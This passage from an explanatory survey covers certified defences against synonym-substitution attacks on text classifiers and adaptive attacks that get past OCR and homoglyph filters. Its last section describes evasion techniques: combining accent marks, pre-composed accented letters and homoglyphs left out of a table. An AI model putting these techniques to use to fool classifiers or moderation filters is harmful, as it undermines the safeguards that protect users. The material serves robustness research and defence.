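| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Every defence helped a lot against these attacks. All but the growth-bound-matrix method also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary reviews, with interval bounds lowering its accuracy by more than 11 percentage points.

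### What a certificate covers

The figures in the table show how a classifier did against three particular searches. A certificate is a proof that no search could succeed within stated limits. Let S(w) be the list of permitted synonyms for the word w, and let S(x) be all the versions of text x that an attacker can make by replacing any of its words with permitted synonyms. A certificate for x, whose correct label is y, proves that:

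f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x)

Nobody can check the 11²⁰⁰ versions of a 200-word review one by one, so the proof has to cover them together. Interval bound propagation does this by calculating the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Suppose a very simple classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores, and returns "positive" if the total is above zero. In an invented review, the scores could lie in these ranges:

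| Word and its synonyms | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| charming | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| slow | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The lowest possible total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so every combination of synonyms leaves the label positive. If the score for "charming" could fall to −0.4, the lowest total would be −0.1 and there would be no certificate.

In this simple classifier, a failed certificate means a successful attack exists, but in a deep network one may not exist. Interval bounds allow for all the numbers in a layer reaching their worst values at once, which may be impossible, so the ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers. Many texts then fail the test although no permitted edit would change their label. Developers can train the network to keep the ranges narrow, but in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, the network trained this way had the lowest accuracy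 on unedited reviews.

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without analysing the network's layers. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and uses statistics on the predictions to show that a limited edit could not change the overall result.

The growth bound matrix limits how strongly each output can react to each input. Let Fᵢ be output i of a layer and xⱼ be number j in its input. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of the matrix is at least as large as the steepest possible slope:

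|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every permitted input

If an edit changes each input number by δⱼ, output i cannot move by more than:

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Suppose the layer outputs logits of 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative, and an edit changes two of its input numbers by 1 and 2. If the positive row of the matrix is (0.5, 0.2), the positive logit can fall by at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, to 1.1. If the negative row is (0.3, 0.3), the negative logit can rise by at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, to −0.1. The positive logit is still higher, so the edit cannot change the label.

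During training, Bouri and Saoud minimise a mixture of the usual loss L and the sum of all the entries in the matrix:

(1 − β) × L + β × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

The setting β controls the weight of the second part. Training the LSTM took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes using interval bounds. The benefit varied between architectures. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6% in a test on 500 reviews, while S4, a newer kind of network, reached only 52.6%.

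Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", about 16.7 points above interval bounds. These numbers match the particle-swarm column in the table above, where the two methods score 84.3% and 67.6%. They measure accuracy under that one attack, not the share of reviews proven robust, and PWWS lowered the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. The inequality is sound, but for the LSTM it covers only one step of the network. Certifying a whole review would require carrying the bounds through every word and the final layer, then checking that the correct logit stays largest.

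Even a valid certificate applies only to one text, one model and one list of synonyms. It doesn't cover a word missing from the list, a misspelling, an inserted word or a homoglyph. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences unrealistically assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The certificate also doesn't show that the label should stay the same. If the list includes "inexpensive" as a synonym of "expensive", the certificate may guarantee a wrong label.

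Bouri and Saoud state that their method does not apply directly to tagging, or to attacks that add or remove words. Taggers would therefore need a different certificate.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The OCR test reused sentences the researchers had made to fool an undefended translation model. An attacker who knows about the OCR step would look for edits that fool the OCR program instead. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) did this in *When Vision Fails* with combining marks, characters that add an accent to the letter before them. The marks change the image as well as the stored text, so displaying the text does not remove them.

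The researchers used the search from *Bad Characters* to choose and place up to five marks, but this time ran it against the whole system, including Microsoft's TrOCR, which read the text. With this defence in place, IBM's toxicity classifier labelled 87.6% of comments correctly before the attack and 31.8% after it. Two marks were enough to push its accuracy below 50%. The translation model's score on chrF, another measure of translation quality, fell from 60.9 to 24.2.

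These edits are visible, so the attack lacks the main advantage of an encoding perturbation, but people could still understand the text. For each of 12 edited comments, between 80.4% and 99.5% of the 194 people surveyed judged correctly whether it was toxic.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before displaying the text, which they say fully stops the attack. But Unicode also has single characters for many accented letters, such as ü, and an attacker who knew about a filter that removed only combining marks could use these instead. The filter could first split such letters into a base letter and a mark, but deleting the marks would then damage text in languages that use accents. In German, "schön" (beautiful) would become "schon" (already), which removes the praise from a review. Where a system has to keep accents, the researchers suggest adversarial training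 instead.

Homoglyph tables have the same weakness. An attacker who obtains the table can search using only look-alikes missing from it, such as the Cyrillic capital І in Shill and Nandi's case. With synonym defences, a search that follows the classifier's scores may miss a damaging edit because training has made those scores less sensitive. An informed attacker could prepare edits on an undefended classifier, as SEP-Attack does with its substitute models, and then try them on the defended one. Bouri and Saoud tested their defence only against standard attacks, not ones designed with it in mind.

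There appears to be no published test of this kind for character cleaning or OCR on sentiment or entity models; the toxicity experiment is the closest. To test a tagger this way, researchers could give the attacker the full cleaning program, run the search on the cleaned text, and count how often a chosen name still loses its tag.
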